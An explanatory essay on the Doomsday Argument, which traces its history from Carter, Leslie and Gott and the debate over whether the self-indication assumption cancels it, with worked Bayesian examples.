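# The Doomsday Argument and Whether the Self-Indication Assumption Cancels It

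## The Doomsday Argument from Carter to Gott, 1983–1996

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. Roughly a hundred billion humans have been born so far, so we would be remarkably early in the order of all human births if hundreds of trillions of people were still to come. Proponents take this as evidence that far fewer are still to come, and conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than we would guess from nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers alone. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s. The philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed it in print between 1989 and 1996, and philosophers and physicists have debated it since. The best-known reply is the self-indication assumption (SIA), which holds that our existence is evidence for a large total population.

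### Urns, cubicles and birth ranks

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) illustrates the reasoning with two urns that look the same from outside. One contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, numbered from 1 upwards. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw a ball from it at random, and get number 7. The chance of drawing 7 is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn. Since you were equally likely to choose either urn, the probability that you chose the ten-ball urn is now about 99.999%.

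That number comes from Bayes's rule. The probability you give a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account is its prior, and the probability you give it afterwards is its posterior. To get from one to the other, multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, meaning the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then scale the results so that they add up to one. For two hypotheses and evidence E:

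$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1) + P(E \mid H_2)\,P(H_2)}$$

Drawing a 7 favours the small urn only because both urns contain a 7 and the small urn has fewer other numbers. The formula does not depend on 7 being low. Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's work in the London Review of Books, illustrates this with an urn that holds either 20 or 40 names. If your name comes out 20th, that favours 20 names, even though 20th is in the middle of a list of 40.

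In the human case, the number on the ball corresponds to your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births. The number of balls corresponds to the total number of humans who will ever live. The draw is harder to match, because nobody selected you at random from all humans. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) takes its place. Under this assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future, within a chosen set called your reference class.

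The main reason to accept SSA is that it looks obviously right in some cases. In Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, a hundred people sit in a hundred cubicles, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, and each person has to guess the colour of their own. If everybody reasons as a random member of the hundred and bets on blue, ninety people win. If everybody flips a coin instead, about fifty do. In a second version, the cubicles are numbered from 1 to 100 and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, every cubicle is occupied, and if it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 are. You find that you are in cubicle 7. Under SSA, the chance of that was one in a hundred given heads and one in ten given tails, so the probability of tails rises from 50% to about 91%.

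This second case is a small version of the Doomsday Argument, and it is much less secure than the first because the number of people who exist is now in doubt. Bostrom concedes in his chapter that the similarity between such cases and actual human history is not enough to establish that SSA applies to human history.

The argument also depends on the choice of reference class, which the standard version takes to be all humans. In 2026 Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* listed Neanderthals, intelligent aliens, and descendants who have turned themselves into cyborgs among the awkward candidates. If the cyborgs fall outside the class, the total number of humans could be small even if our successors have a long and populous future, so a small total would not necessarily mean doom. Bostrom later rejected the idea that everyone must use one fixed class.

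Now the numbers. Suppose there are only two possibilities: either 200 billion humans will live in total, or 200 trillion. Both Bostrom and the physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, use this pair. Suppose also that, from the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids, you give the smaller total a prior of 10%. Your birth rank is 60 billion on the estimate that Bostrom and Olum used, or 117 billion on a more recent one. Either figure fits both hypotheses, so it makes no difference to the calculation which is right. Under SSA the chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the posterior for the smaller total is

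$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.0009} \approx 99.1\%$$

The doomsday shift is this rise in the probability of early extinction when SSA is applied to one's birth rank. Its size depends on the ratio of the two totals, but the final probability also depends on the prior. A prior of 1% for the smaller total becomes 91%, one in a thousand becomes roughly 50%, and one in 100,000 becomes only about 1%.

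That prior is odd because it has to be the probability you would assign while ignoring your birth rank, and nobody has ever been in that position. Bostrom suggests asking what you would have believed if you hadn't known your rank, though he offers this only as an aid to thinking. Greenberg further objects that any real estimate of the risk of extinction starts from the present and takes for granted that humanity has got this far. The person making the estimate is therefore alive at the starting point whichever hypothesis is true, and learns nothing from being there. Greenberg does not dispute Bayes's rule, but denies that a person who happens to be around to ask the question can count as a random draw from the whole of human history.

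### What Carter published, and what he did not

Accounts of the argument usually begin with Carter in 1983, when he published a paper in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. But Bostrom writes that Carter was first and "did not publish on the issue". The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2002) also writes, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, that Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s and Leslie published it in 1989.

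The printed paper, Carter (1983), *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, is about the past and does not discuss human extinction. Carter later restated its central puzzle, which is that evolution on Earth took about half the time the Sun makes available. There is no reason why the pace of biology should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligent life typically evolved in far less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves near a young sun. We don't, so it probably takes far longer, and planets where it happens in time are rare and lucky. Carter concludes from this in the abstract that the chain of evolution contained at least one highly improbable link and probably no more than two.

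Carter's 1983 paper shares a method with the Doomsday Argument. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a close reading of the paper, finds that in all three of Carter's examples, taking into account the conditions for an observer to exist changes how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another.

Carter's two accounts of how he first presented the argument differ slightly. Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, dates his first forecast of the human future to about a quarter of a century earlier and cites the 1983 paper for it. Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, written for his 80th birthday, says he first put the argument forward at 40, at a Cambridge meeting organised by the cosmologist Martin Rees, and did not publish it. The later account matches what Bostrom and Ćirković say and fits the abstract better. Carter most likely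 presented the argument in a talk in about 1982 and then published a paper that applied the same reasoning to evolution.

Carter eventually set out the argument himself in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004). He treats the anthropic principle as a rule for assigning prior probabilities, under which the probability of your own situation is spread evenly, within a given model, over all observers sufficiently like you. This is very close to SSA. Applied to birth order, it makes it unlikely that we come exceptionally early in our civilisation, and hence unlikely that a much larger number of people will follow us. Carter was responding to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had rejected the argument in *Nature* in 1996. He took Dyson to be relying on an "autocentric" principle, which gives no prior probability to any position except the one you actually occupy. Carter accepted that this principle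 is consistent but objected that it draws an arbitrary line between oneself and other people who are plainly comparable.

Carter's forecast is also milder than the argument's name suggests. The 2007 essay describes two ways the number of future people could stay modest: a sudden cut-off through war or environmental disaster, or a gentle, controlled decline in population like those already begun in some developed countries. The reasoning limits the total number of births, which a small population could spread over a very long time.

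### Leslie's estimate of the danger

Leslie heard of Carter's idea through the physicist Frank Tipler and became its most persistent defender. His book *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996) combines the argument with a survey of threats that could kill everybody. He included the survey because the argument is Bayesian and needs a prior probability of extinction, which he wanted to base on the known threats.

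In an article for *Times Higher Education* shortly before the book came out, Leslie listed threats to human survival, including accidental nuclear war, diseases made by gene-splicing, the loss of the ozone layer, and runaway warming driven by methane that the warming itself releases. More exotic threats included a particle accelerator that tips space into a lower-energy state and destroys the galaxy, tiny self-copying machines that multiply out of control, and computers that replace us with the approval of some of the people building them. He put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate", and raised it to 40% after taking the Doomsday Argument into account.

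The reasoning is the same as in the urn example, though Leslie preferred to put it in terms of being ordinary. Because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If the species ended in the next century, our position in its history would be unremarkable. If it went on to colonise the galaxy, perhaps one human in ten million, or fewer, would have lived when we did. Leslie compares this with a universe in which 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size will arise. One of them has to be the first, but you shouldn't readily believe that it is yours, since only about one in 100,000 of the individuals who believed that about their own civilisation would be right.

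A shift from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 13, from 1:19 to 2:3. The factor of 1,000 from the worked example would have raised 5% to 98%. So Leslie was applying the argument at a small fraction of that strength, and the article contains no calculation showing where the 40% comes from.

Indeterminism is one reason for Leslie's caution about the argument. An urn contains a definite number of balls before anyone draws from it. If the course of history is already settled, even unforeseeably, there is likewise a definite total of humans, and our birth ranks can be treated as draws from it. If the world is radically indeterministic, and humanity's survival depends on events that nothing has yet decided, there is no such total to draw from. Leslie therefore makes the argument's force depend on how far the future is settled. Olum suspects that a problem about timing underlies this condition,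 and illustrates it with an experiment. An experimenter must fill rooms 1 to 10 before a coin toss decides whether to fill another 990. If nobody can predict the toss, she cannot give you an equal chance of each of the thousand rooms in the case where all are filled, because she must decide whether to put you in the first ten before she knows whether the rest will be used.

Greenberg's objections to Leslie concern the urn analogy. Ball 3 is evidence for a small urn only if every ball had the same chance of being drawn. Suppose the urn might hold a hundred balls, but balls 11 to 100 are heavy and lie at the bottom out of reach. Then drawing ball 3 gives you no evidence about whether they are there. It must also be certain that the ball you drew would have been in the urn even if the urn were small. Suppose the small urn holds ten balls taken from anywhere between 1 and 100. Then you are no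 more likely to draw ball 3 from the small urn than from the large one, because it might not have been in the small one. Leslie's discussion of typical and exceptional positions does not address whether people are more like the balls that are sure to be there or the balls that might have been missing, and most of the later dispute is about this question.

Leslie did not see the argument as a reason for despair. The posterior depends on the prior, so anything that makes nuclear war or a new plague less likely still improves our prospects after the shift. The improvement can be small, though. In the worked example, cutting the prior risk from 10% to 1% lowers the posterior only from 99.1% to 91%.

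### Gott's interval

Gott came to the subject through a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old and he wondered how long it would stand. As Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, he reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the future is a third as long as the past. He told a friend that, with 50% probability, the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

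The published version, Gott (1993), *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, asks for 95% instead. Call the total lifespan of something T, and the part of it that has already passed t_past. If you are observing at a random moment, the fraction f = t_past/T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975, which is to say between 1/40 and 39/40. The part still to come is T − t_past, and its ratio to the past is

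$$\frac{t_{\text{future}}}{t_{\text{past}}} = \frac{1-f}{f}$$

At f = 1/40 the ratio is 39, and at f = 39/40 it is 1/39. So with 95% confidence, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott put the age of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years, which gives our species between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Gott liked to test his rule. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Of the 312 cases decided by 2007, the 95% interval had been right in 295, or 94.55%. That is impressive calibration, but the interval is very wide, with an upper bound 1,521 times the lower, and the rule does worse on things that have existed only briefly. Olum collected the running times of Broadway shows over twenty years. Gott's rule gives a show that has been open for four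 days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but only 78% of such shows in Olum's data did.

Gott himself excludes some cases, such as using the rule at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because you are there specifically to see it begin. Bostrom objects that the problem is much more general. If you belong to a gang that is ready to blow up Stonehenge tonight, it would be absurd to forecast the monument's future from its age alone. Gott's 1993 derivation can't take such information into account because it contains no prior. Philip Ball's *Are you confident about that?* (2005) describes a related complaint by the biostatistician Steven Goodman, that Gott was assigning equal probabilities to possibilities about which we know nothing, and getting knowledge out of ignorance.

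Gott supplied a prior in 1994. It was the "vague" prior of the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which the probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T, so that a lifespan between 10 and 100 years is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. The likelihood of finding yourself at exactly t_past, given T, is also 1/T, provided that T is larger than t_past. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/T². Summing this from any value Z upwards, and scaling so that the whole comes to one, gives

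$$P(T > Z) = \frac{t_{\text{past}}}{Z}$$

The future is more than 39 times as long as the past only if the total is more than 40 times as long as the past, and the probability of that is 1/40, or 2.5%. The lower end works out the same way, so the two limits together give exactly the original interval.

It is unclear whether anybody really has such a prior. It adds up to one only if it is cut off somewhere, and Gott proposed an upper limit of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. Olum points out that, on the day the Berlin Wall was built, this prior would have given it a chance of about one in a million of lasting between one year and 100,000 years. Gott defends the prior as expressing ignorance of the right timescale, without denying that there is one. He adds that we have no records of other intelligent species to go on, so anyone's personal prior for the human race would be speculation. Critics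 have also charged that he ignores the greater chance of coming across long-lived things than short-lived ones.

Carter and Leslie's version starts from an estimate of the risks and updates it, so two people with different estimates will still disagree afterwards. Gott's version uses only one number and gives everybody the same interval. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) judges Leslie's Bayesian version to have the more robust basis, which seems right for forecasting human extinction, because we know something about the dangers.

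The two versions also count different things. Gott arrived at 7.8 million years by treating the present as a random moment in the life of the species. Treating it as the moment of a random person is different, because so many of the people who have ever lived did so recently. Using births instead of years in the formula gives a much shorter forecast. With 70 billion people born so far, the upper limit is 2.7 trillion more births, which would take about 19,000 years at the birth rate of the 1990s.

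Most of the figures quoted today come from this second way of counting. In June 2026 Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* started from an estimate of 117 billion births to date. There is a 95% chance that a random person is not among the first 5% of all humans, so with 95% confidence the final total is at most 20 × 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. Subtracting the 117 billion people already born leaves 2.223 trillion, which would take 17,100 years at 130 million births a year. This figure is an upper limit, not an expected date. On the same assumptions, there is an even chance that no more than another 117 billion people will be born, which would take 900 years.

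## The self-indication assumption and how it cancels the argument, 1992–2002

Carter, Leslie and Gott all drew conclusions from when we live but took our existence for granted. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Bostrom named, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers. If 200 trillion people will ever live, there are a thousand times as many people you could be than if only 200 billion will. Your existence therefore favours the larger total, while your low birth rank favours the smaller one.

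In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom credits the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks with first raising this kind of objection, in 1992, but finds Dieks's version hard to follow. The physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) gave the first proof that the two effects cancel exactly, in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*. The philosophers Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, also found that the effects cancel in simple cases, apparently without knowing of the earlier proof.

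### The calculation

Let P₀(N) be the probability, on the ordinary evidence about wars and asteroids, that N humans will live in total. This probability does not assume that you are one of them. Under SIA, learning that you exist multiplies it by N:

$$P(N \mid \text{you exist}) = \frac{N\,P_0(N)}{E_0}, \qquad E_0 = \sum_{n} n\,P_0(n)$$

Here E₀ is the expected total population, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Next you learn your birth rank, k. Under SSA the chance of having that rank is 1/N, provided that N is at least k. Multiplying the two gives

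$$P(N \mid \text{rank } k) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N} \times N\,P_0(N) \;=\; P_0(N) \qquad (N \geq k)$$

The result is the prior you started with, except that totals too small to include you have dropped out.

In the running example, the total of 200 billion had a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Learning that you exist makes the larger total a thousand times better supported, so the odds on the smaller one fall to 1 to 9,000:

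$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{0.1}{900.1} \approx 0.011\%$$

Your birth rank is then a thousand times more likely if the total is the smaller one. This returns the odds to 1 to 9 and the probability of the smaller total to 10%, compared with 99.1% under SSA without SIA.

Kopf and colleagues compare this to choosing a house. Suppose one road has 10 houses and another has 1,000. If you pick a road by tossing a coin, each has a probability of one half. If you instead pick a house at random from all 1,010, the chance that it is on the short road is only about 1%. If you then learn that this house is the seventh from the north end, the probability of the short road goes back to one half, because each road has exactly one seventh house.

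The cancellation is exact only if the weight for existing is proportional to N. If the weight grew only with the square root of N, existing would favour the larger total by a factor of about 32, but birth rank would still favour the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. The smaller total would then have a probability of about 78%.

The cancellation also requires both steps to count the same observers. Suppose that 200 quadrillion extraterrestrials will exist whatever happens to us. If the first step counts them along with humans, the two hypotheses differ in total by only about a tenth of a percent, so your existence is almost no evidence about the human future. If the second step ranks you among humans alone, almost all of the doomsday shift remains. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose an alternative to SIA in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that produces the shift differently.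 They agree that a factor of N for existing would cancel a factor of 1/N for birth rank, but their own method includes a further factor of 1/N for being the person selected.

The last condition is that E₀ must be finite, which can fail even when the prior is proper. If the probability of a total of N is proportional to 1/N², the probabilities have a finite sum, but multiplying each by N makes them proportional to 1/N, and their sum is then infinite. Somebody who knows only that they exist then has no probability distribution over N. Bostrom avoids the problem by assuming a maximum population, and Bartha and Hitchcock suggest non-standard probability measures for the more complex cases.

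Kopf and colleagues also give a more general version of the result, in which the ranks need not be equally likely. It requires only that the chance of your being, say, the 60-billionth human does not depend on how many humans come after. They admit that this condition is unrealistic if you consider everything you know about yourself. For example, people who know about nuclear weapons may be more likely than others to live near the end of human history.

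### Dieks on what an ordinary estimate already contains

The calculation treats 10% as a probability that doesn't take your existence into account. Kopf and colleagues think this is the natural starting point, because a theory of human history would give probabilities for histories whether or not you were in them. But they do not claim to have refuted the Doomsday Argument. If 10% is instead the probability you should assign when you know that you exist but not when, then learning your birth rank raises it to 99.1%.

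Dieks (2007) rejects both of these starting points. Like Greenberg, he argues in *Reasoning about the future* that ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history. If astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, you can use their number as a forecast only because you know that those thousand years are still ahead. On this view, the 10% already takes your birth rank into account, so updating on your birth rank would count it twice.

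Dieks accepts that there is a probability shift, but says it begins when someone forgets the date. That person has to allow for the possibility of living far in the future, which requires humanity to survive its present dangers, so they should consider early extinction much less likely. In the example, to assign early extinction a probability of 10% after learning your rank, you must have assigned it 0.011% before, the same figure that SIA gave. Learning the date again cancels the shift. Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, had already called the Doomsday Argument "formally valid, but ineffective", since it relates a prior to a posterior but does not determine what either should be.

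Dieks insists that none of this relies on SIA, but Bostrom, in an annotated bibliography also called *The Doomsday Argument*, describes him as a "closet supporter of SIA" who would vigorously deny it. Bostrom is right about the numbers, because anybody who applies SSA to birth rank and still holds a probability of 10% afterwards is committed to 0.011% beforehand. But Dieks has different reasons. He starts from how people use forecasts, which is hard to fault, and doesn't need to think of existing as a piece of luck. His account doesn't explain why somebody who had never known the date should begin at 0.011%, and SIA is the obvious explanation.

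Dieks draws a parallel with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which an experimenter puts a woman to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, which rises to one half when she learns that it is Monday. "Halfers" start at one half and rise to two thirds. The experimenter could instead toss the coin on Monday night, in which case halfers would give a probability of two thirds to heads on a fair coin not yet tossed. Dieks argues that thirders should regard the Doomsday Argument as ineffective and that halfers should accept that doom is imminent. He also argues that halfers are wrong.

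The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related complaint in *Reasoning about doom*, that we know far more about humanity than our birth rank. The past growth of the human population is evidence for a larger total, just as you would expect a colony of bacteria that has doubled every hour for days to go on growing for a while. Schwarz then offers a case without these complications, in which we have built a device that will either kill everybody or secure our survival for millions of years, depending on whether an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. The obvious probability of doom is one half, but under SSA our early birth rank makes doom almost certain, which seems unreasonable. Dieks can say that one half was already the right answer for people living now.

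### God's Coin Toss

Olum reaches the same result by arguing that we should treat people who might have existed in the same way as people who do. His main example is a thought experiment, also used by Leslie and Bostrom, in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, God creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

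Leslie and Bostrom would start by giving heads a probability of one half, because the coin is fair. Being in one of the first ten rooms is certain given heads and has a chance of one in a hundred given tails, so seeing such a room number would raise their probability for heads to about 99%. Olum starts at about 99% for tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. After learning that the room is one of the first ten, he gives each outcome a probability of one half. If God had created both groups instead of tossing a coin, all three would reason as Olum does. They would think you were probably in the large group before you looked at your number, and equally likely to be in either group once you saw that it was one of the first ten.

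To find out what divides them, Olum replaces God with an experimenter and a large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. In the random version, she tosses the coin and picks ten or a thousand volunteers by lot. You are a hundred times more likely to be picked if the coin landed tails, so being picked should make you about 99% sure of tails, and learning that you have a low room number should bring that probability back to one half. In the guaranteed version, she decides in advance to include you, along with nine or 999 others. You then learn nothing about the coin from taking part, and a low room number should make you about 99% sure of heads. Nobody disputes either answer. The Doomsday Argument works if being born is like the guaranteed version and fails if it is like the random one.

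Olum argues from asymmetry that the guaranteed version can't be everybody's situation. The experimenter can promise a place to at most ten people, because she has only ten places if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand people got in without a promise and have to reason differently. In God's Coin Toss, everybody is in the same position. Knowing that you exist doesn't make your case like the guaranteed version, since volunteers in the random version also know they were picked. For your birth to be like the guaranteed version, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin fell, but was not bound to create most of the others if it fell tails.

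Leslie had answered an earlier form of this argument in 1992, in a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote. Holding a ticket in an ordinary lottery can suggest that many tickets were sold, because you would have existed with or without one. But he thought it wrong to picture ourselves as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with higher hopes the more bodies there would be. This is a fair objection to the random version, in which the people in the waiting rooms exist whether or not they are picked. The asymmetry argument is a problem for SSA, but it does not show that a pool of people waiting to be picked existed before we were born.

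Olum's argument from discontinuity varies the number of people that heads creates. Suppose that tails creates ten billion people and heads creates a known, smaller number. If heads creates nobody, you can be certain of tails. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as heads creates fewer people, and with one person it is about one in ten billion. Under the reasoning of Leslie and Bostrom, before anyone looks at a room number, the probability stays at one half down to one person and then drops to zero. Olum finds this jump strange. It is less strange on Bostrom's view that your existence counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, because your existence then doesn't count against heads if heads creates even one person.

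Olum's other arguments are about what the doomsday shift depends on, such as the choice of reference class. Suppose that a fair coin toss creates ten humans if it lands heads, and the same ten plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. Without SIA, heads is almost certain if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, and has a probability of one half if they don't. You would need to know about the minds of chimpanzees to work out how the coin fell, even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee. Under SIA, the probability of heads is one half either way.

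The shift also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin lands both ways and both groups of people exist, so even defenders of the Doomsday Argument agree that it does not apply. Olum finds it very odd that the chance of a disaster should depend on which interpretation is correct. He objects in the same way to its dependence on extraterrestrials. Under SSA alone, the shift disappears if we know that the universe contains both short-lived and long-lived civilisations in known proportions. Bostrom replies to this second objection that distant aliens have no physical effect on our survival, only on what we should believe about it, and that beliefs about near and distant things often bear on each other.

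In a last example, a gambler will spend her winnings on space colonies. Winning would lead to a far larger population, so under SSA her early birth rank makes a pair of fair dice less likely to fall in her favour. Olum takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning, and he thinks it leaves out the extra weight for larger populations.

### Bets in a single world

Olum also asks how people in God's Coin Toss ought to bet. Suppose God tosses the coin many times and creates a group of people after each toss. Either result puts ten people in rooms 1 to 10, so about half the people in those rooms are there because of heads. If everyone in those rooms were 99% sure of heads and staked $99 to win $1, they would lose $49 each on average. Leslie agrees that there is no doomsday shift when all these groups exist, so his conclusion depends on there being only one toss.

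Leslie accepts this and denies that it is a problem. In *The End of the World* he writes that, in cases like this, we must not estimate probabilities by asking which bets would win most over endless repetitions. There is some sense in this, because if everyone guesses heads in a low room and tails in a high one, at least 99% of the people who exist guess correctly however the one real toss lands. If it lands heads, everyone is right, and if it lands tails, 990 people out of a thousand are.

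But the 990 people in high rooms already know how the coin fell, so their success doesn't help someone in a low room decide how to bet. The repeated series seems the better guide for that person. Olum concedes that not everyone defines probability by betting, but thinks a method is flawed if its odds differ so much from those a bettor should accept.

### The same correction to Gott's rule

Gott's rule needs a similar correction, and here the case for it is much stronger. Gott included the factor of 1/T for catching something at its present age, but not the greater chance of finding long-lived things still going. A play that runs for ten weeks is open on ten times as many evenings as one that runs for a week, so a tourist who arrives at a random time is ten times as likely to find it open. With that factor of T included,

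$$P(T \mid t_{\text{past}}) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T} \times T\,P(T) \;=\; P(T) \qquad (T > t_{\text{past}})$$

You learn from the present age only that the lifespan is at least that long. The physicist Carlton Caves reached the same conclusion in two papers. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) shows that the factor of T must be included because it follows from Gott's own assumption that we arrive at no special time.

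Radioactive nuclei are a good test of Gott's method, because physicists know exactly how their lifetimes are distributed. A nucleus has the same chance of surviving another hour however long it has already lasted. Olum shows that Gott's method, applied to a nucleus of known age, puts an incorrect factor of 1/T into the distribution of lifetimes, and that weighting by T removes it. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, considers an excited atom with a mean lifetime of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour, but the true figure is 5%. Gott conceded that his rule does not apply when the decay rate is known.

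The nuclei support SIA only by analogy. Long-lived and short-lived nuclei both exist, and we might encounter either, whereas SIA gives extra weight to a large human population that may never exist. Olum himself says the matter is clear in Gott's case but less clear in Carter and Leslie's.

One reason so many of Gott's predictions came true is that his two mistakes partly offset each other. His prior, proportional to 1/T, gives long lifespans too much weight for most things, and leaving out the factor of T gives them too little. With the factor included, Gott's rule is correct for a prior proportional to 1/T², which Caves shows is the right one for something with no identifiable timescale. Olum found roughly this pattern among Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The most common runs were about 50 to 100 days, and beyond that the frequency of a run of length T fell roughly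 as 1/T^1.7. The rule therefore does fairly well for shows that have run for a while. It does badly for new ones, such as Olum's four-day-old shows, but few of the shows in Gott's own test were that new.

The way Gott tested the rule also favoured it. In any large group chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives, and about 95% will be in the middle 95%. That is enough to explain the success of the 1993 forecasts for heads of state and government, but it does not make the forecast for any particular leader a good one. In 1999 Caves illustrated this with a list of 24 dogs owned by people in his physics department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour.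 Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. By June 2008 all six were dead, and Caves would have won every bet.

The corrected calculation does not change what we already believed, on other grounds, about how long the human race will last. Olum thinks the past length of our history is irrelevant to many of the dangers, because they come from our new ability to destroy ourselves and our lack of good safeguards. He sees a real chance of extinction or technological collapse fairly soon and, if we avoid that, a good chance of spreading through the galaxy and lasting a very long time. His expectation therefore has two peaks, whereas Gott's rule requires a smooth 1/T² curve.

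## Bostrom's rejection of both principles' conclusions, and the dispute since 2002

Bostrom agrees that SIA cancels the doomsday shift exactly, but finds SIA implausible. Replying to Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Bostrom and Ćirković call SIA "a blind alley" but deny that rejecting it commits anyone to the Doomsday Argument, which they consider inconclusive. Bostrom therefore needs both a reason to reject SIA and another way to stop the doomsday shift.

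### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's objection to SIA comes from a thought experiment. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory down to two equally plausible ones. On theory T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on T2 it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. T2 has a trillion times as many observers, so under SIA it is already a trillion times more likely. Birth rank can't cancel this, because the philosopher does not know how many observers elsewhere in the cosmos came before us. Bostrom regards the result as close to a refutation of SIA.

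Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally probable, but suggests that perhaps they shouldn't. Suppose a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. If you refuse, you presumably think the chance of being paid is below one in ten. If you also refuse when the promise rises to ten million dollars, you must think the chance is below one in ten million. So your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. In the same way, a theory's prior might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, and SIA would then make T2 only as probable as T1.

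Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists readily propose enormous or infinite universes. They then change the example so that a penalty on size makes no difference. Theories T3 and T4 are equally plausible and agree about the size of the universe, but on T4 observers are a trillion times more densely spread. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that T4 is correct, and loses when an experiment favors T3. The experiment had a one in a million chance of being misleading, but T4 has a trillion times as many observers, so the philosopher still gives T3 a probability of only about one in a million and gladly bets again.

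Olum could penalise theories for their number of observers instead of their size, but a penalty of 1/N would cancel SIA's factor of N, and birth rank would then produce the doomsday shift again. This seems to me decisive against Olum's repair, though not against someone who accepts that the presumptuous philosopher is right.

Leslie's objection to SIA uses a real theory, Marochnik's, which holds that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance. If Marochnik had predicted this before anyone knew where the Sun was, the prediction's success would surely count as strong support. If one star in a hundred is in the right zone, SIA gives the rival theory that planets are everywhere a hundredfold initial advantage, because it implies a hundred times as many observers.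 But finding the Sun in the zone is a hundred times likelier on Marochnik's theory, so the two theories end up equally probable.

Olum admits that this is counterintuitive. He replies that the observation greatly raises the probability of Marochnik's theory, but from a low starting point. If both kinds of galaxy existed, half of the planets in positions like ours would be in galaxies with planets everywhere, so we couldn't tell from our position which kind we were in. This reply uses the same arithmetic as the reply to the Doomsday Argument, so it is hard to see how anyone could accept only one of them.

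### Exploding stars and a lazy Adam

SSA without SIA has strange consequences too, at least if your reference class contains all observers. Bostrom collects some of them in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* to prepare the way for a better theory. In Olum's version of one, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth but not kill everybody. We resolve to colonise space if it explodes, so that a thousand times as many people will eventually live. Our birth ranks would then be extraordinarily low, so under SSA the probability of an explosion drops from 90% to about 0.9%. The same reasoning applies if the star exploded, or failed to, years ago and the light hasn't reached us yet.

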